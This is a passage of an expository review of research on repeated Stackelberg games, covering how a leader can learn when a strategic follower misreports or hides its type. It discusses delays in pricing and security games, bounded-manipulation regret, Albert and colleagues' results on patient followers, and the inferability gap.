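The same quantity determines when the follower hides in the three-action game. Suppose the game never ends, and the leader plays A3 for a while after its test, whatever the answer was. The follower's threshold is then the earlier formula with γ^D/(1 − γ) in place of n. With γ = 0.9 and no extra delay (D = 1), followers refuse if α is below about 0.60. With D = 22, the threshold falls just below 0.5, so the follower with α = 0.5 answers honestly.

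A follower that is nearly indifferent between actions can still lie with little loss, so the leader's method has to tolerate small errors. In the earlier patrol game, with γ = 0.9 and a delay of 76 nights, the attacker can gain no more than 0.01 from a lie. Its payoffs from the two sites differ by less than that only if p, the guard's coverage of site 1, is within 0.0025 of the best value, 0.75. The guard can therefore trust every answer outside that band and settle on a p slightly above it. The extra coverage lowers the guard's payoff by a few thousandths a night, whereas coverage just below 0.75 would lower it by about 1.75.

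For security games with n sites, Haghtalab and colleagues found a search method that such lies barely affect. It looks for the guard strategy that gives the attacker its lowest possible payoff. The guard's best strategy that wastes no protection on sites the attacker would ignore has this property, and the attacker's payoff is easier to search because, unlike the guard's, it doesn't jump at the boundaries. In the patrol game, the attacker's best payoff falls as p rises to 0.75 and then rises, so its lowest point marks the guard's best choice. The method also reduces the number of queries from on the order of n³ to roughly n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

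Waiting increases the leader's regret. The simplest way to use delayed answers is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the regret by D. Collecting answers in batches is usually better. In pricing, it adds only a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ) to the regret, and in security games that term is also multiplied by the number of sites. Both cases also have versions for a leader who doesn't know γ, which try longer and longer delays.

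All of this depends on the follower being less patient than the leader. As γ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit and the guarantee becomes vacuous. This is consistent with the No Learning Theorem, which applies when the buyer is as patient as the seller.

### A follower with a limited budget for lies

A follower may be patient but limited in how much it can lie. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much damage a given amount of lying can do. Their leader estimates one hidden number from noisy observations of the follower's actions and sets its incentives based on that estimate. The follower wants the leader to believe a different number. It can shift its actions to mislead the leader, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the square of each shift.

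If C limits the expected total of these squared shifts over T rounds, suitably scaled, the lowest regret the leader can guarantee is of order

max(ln T, min(C, T)).

A follower with a small fixed budget therefore makes little difference in a long game. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the leader keeps losing throughout the game. The paper cites earlier work on the same game by Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026), in which a leader who explores first and then commits has regret of order √T against a myopic follower. A far-sighted follower, however, may prefer to make the regret grow in proportion to T.

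The lower bound holds because a follower can imitate a nearby type. If the leader could quickly tell two nearby types apart, one of them would gain by adding a constant shift to its actions to match the other's, and the leader would see identical data from both. The leader can achieve the best possible rate, without knowing C, by correcting each observation for the incentive in force at the time and averaging all the corrected observations so far.

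A little lying by the follower can even help a leader whose method is poor. In one example, the leader uses only the latest observation, and its estimate averages 0.46 times the true number. The follower wants the estimate to be three times the true number. With a very small budget, the follower raises the average to 0.48, and the leader's regret per round falls from 0.1461 to 0.1457. With a budget about 30 times larger, the regret rises to 0.1546. The improvement is only 0.3 per cent, and the leader could have removed the bias by using a better rule.

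### Can the leader still learn from a patient follower?

Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an exception and that leaders can usually learn something useful even from a fully strategic follower. They change the pricing example so that the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The best fixed policy is to charge 22 with probability 2/3 and 61 otherwise. The buyer decides before the price is drawn, so it faces an average price of 35, and the seller earns 23.3 a round. Over two rounds, the seller does better by charging 61 first and switching to this policy only if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 gains 70 by accepting twice and 61 by refusing first, so it accepts, and the seller averages 26.2 a round.

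Hiding fails here because refusing a price of 61 costs this buyer 35, while refusing 96 cost it nothing. But if the lower price lasted two rounds instead of one, refusing would be profitable again, so in a three-round game the seller would have to save the price cut for the last round.

The general proof uses the same method. The leader plays its best fixed strategy in every round but the last. The proof requires that some group of types respond to that strategy with actions that no other type would choose, and that the leader prefer a different strategy against that group alone. In the last round, the leader switches to that different strategy only if every earlier response matched the group's. A follower outside the group would lose payoff in every earlier round by pretending to belong to it and could gain only in the last, so no follower pretends if the game is long enough.

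This guarantees an improvement in only one round, so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Another theorem in the paper gives a better guarantee. Over T rounds, the best policy's average payoff comes within order 1/√T of what the leader could earn in one round by asking the follower its type and offering a menu of strategies that makes honesty the best reply. The theorem requires a menu under which each type strictly prefers to tell the truth.

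Albert and colleagues tested how often learning is useful by drawing payoffs at random and checking each game for a suitable group of types. Such a group existed in 40 of 100 games with two types and five actions for each player, and in 98 of 100 games with five types and 15 follower actions. They prove that the chance of finding no such group falls at least as fast as one over the number of types.

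"Most games" here means games in which each type's payoffs are drawn independently and no response tends to suit every type. Real followers often share preferences. For example, all buyers like lower prices. In the three-action game, all drivers answer A3 with B2, so the game has no suitable group. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the leader in that game can still gain by testing A1 if at least ten rounds follow.

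The result also requires the leader to commit to its whole policy in advance, and the follower to know and believe that policy. The leader must know every possible follower type and how likely each one is, the follower's type must never change, and the game must be long enough. Albert and colleagues report that Balseiro, Kim and Russo showed in 2021 that a leader in a related setting gains nothing from a policy that changes over time if the leader judges policies by the worst case instead of by an average over known probabilities.

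One of the paper's examples contains a mistake that shows how easily a policy can give the follower a reason to lie. The leader earns 1 if it matches the follower's action and 0 otherwise. One type of follower always prefers action 0 and the other always prefers action 1, but both types earn 1 when the leader's action differs from theirs and only 0.5 when it matches. The proposed policy plays action 0 until the follower plays action 1, then switches permanently to action 1.

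In a game of three or more rounds, the type that prefers action 0 can gain by lying, although according to the paper both types respond honestly. It can play 1 once, giving up 0.5, and then earn an extra 0.5 in every later round, while the leader earns nothing from that type. The leader can remove this incentive by copying the follower's most recent action. Each lie then earns the follower an extra 0.5 in only one round, which equals what it gave up. The leader therefore earns the total reported in the paper, as long as followers are honest when they have nothing to gain by lying.

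### When the follower is learning too

A follower who can't see the leader's strategy may have to infer it from the leader's past moves, including its probes. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies a follower who responds to how often the leader has taken each action. The inferability gap is the paper's term for how much worse the leader does against this follower than against one who knows the strategy.

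Conitzer's Up and Down game shows how large the gap can be. The leader earned 2.49 by playing Down with probability 0.51. But a follower who has watched 100 rounds of this strategy will, with probability 0.38, have seen Down less than half the time and will then play Left. This risk lowers the leader's expected payoff in the next round to about 1.73, less than the 2 it would get by always playing Down. If the leader instead plays Down with probability 0.7, the follower is almost certain to play Right, and the leader earns 2.3.

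Karabag and colleagues prove that in several kinds of game the gap after k rounds is at most of order 1/√k and is smaller for less random strategies. They measure randomness by the square root of Σ x(1 − x), where x is the probability of each action. A leader who always plays the same action has no gap after the first round. In their experiments, leaders who gave up some payoff to be more predictable earned more in the early rounds than leaders who used the best strategy against a fully informed follower.

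Their leader uses one fixed strategy, so the results don't directly cover a leader who probes with one strategy and then switches to another. Such a leader would face the same delay as the guard whose attacker responds to average past coverage. After ten probes with Up in Conitzer's game, the leader would have to play Down for ten rounds, earning 0 in each, before the follower switched to Right. The leader could avoid this delay by announcing that the test is over, if the follower believed it.

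Karabag and colleagues also consider a follower who sorts leaders into a few kinds, such as a pedestrian who thinks of drivers as either aggressive or defensive. The pedestrian may misclassify a car that edges forward only to test their reaction.

The follower may also be learning about its own payoffs. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) examines two players who each explore for a fixed time and then commit to whatever looked best. If the leader stops exploring first, both players' regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The follower isn't hiding anything in this case, but the leader has judged its own moves by responses the follower was still experimenting with. The leader would have learned more by testing those moves again after the follower had stopped exploring.
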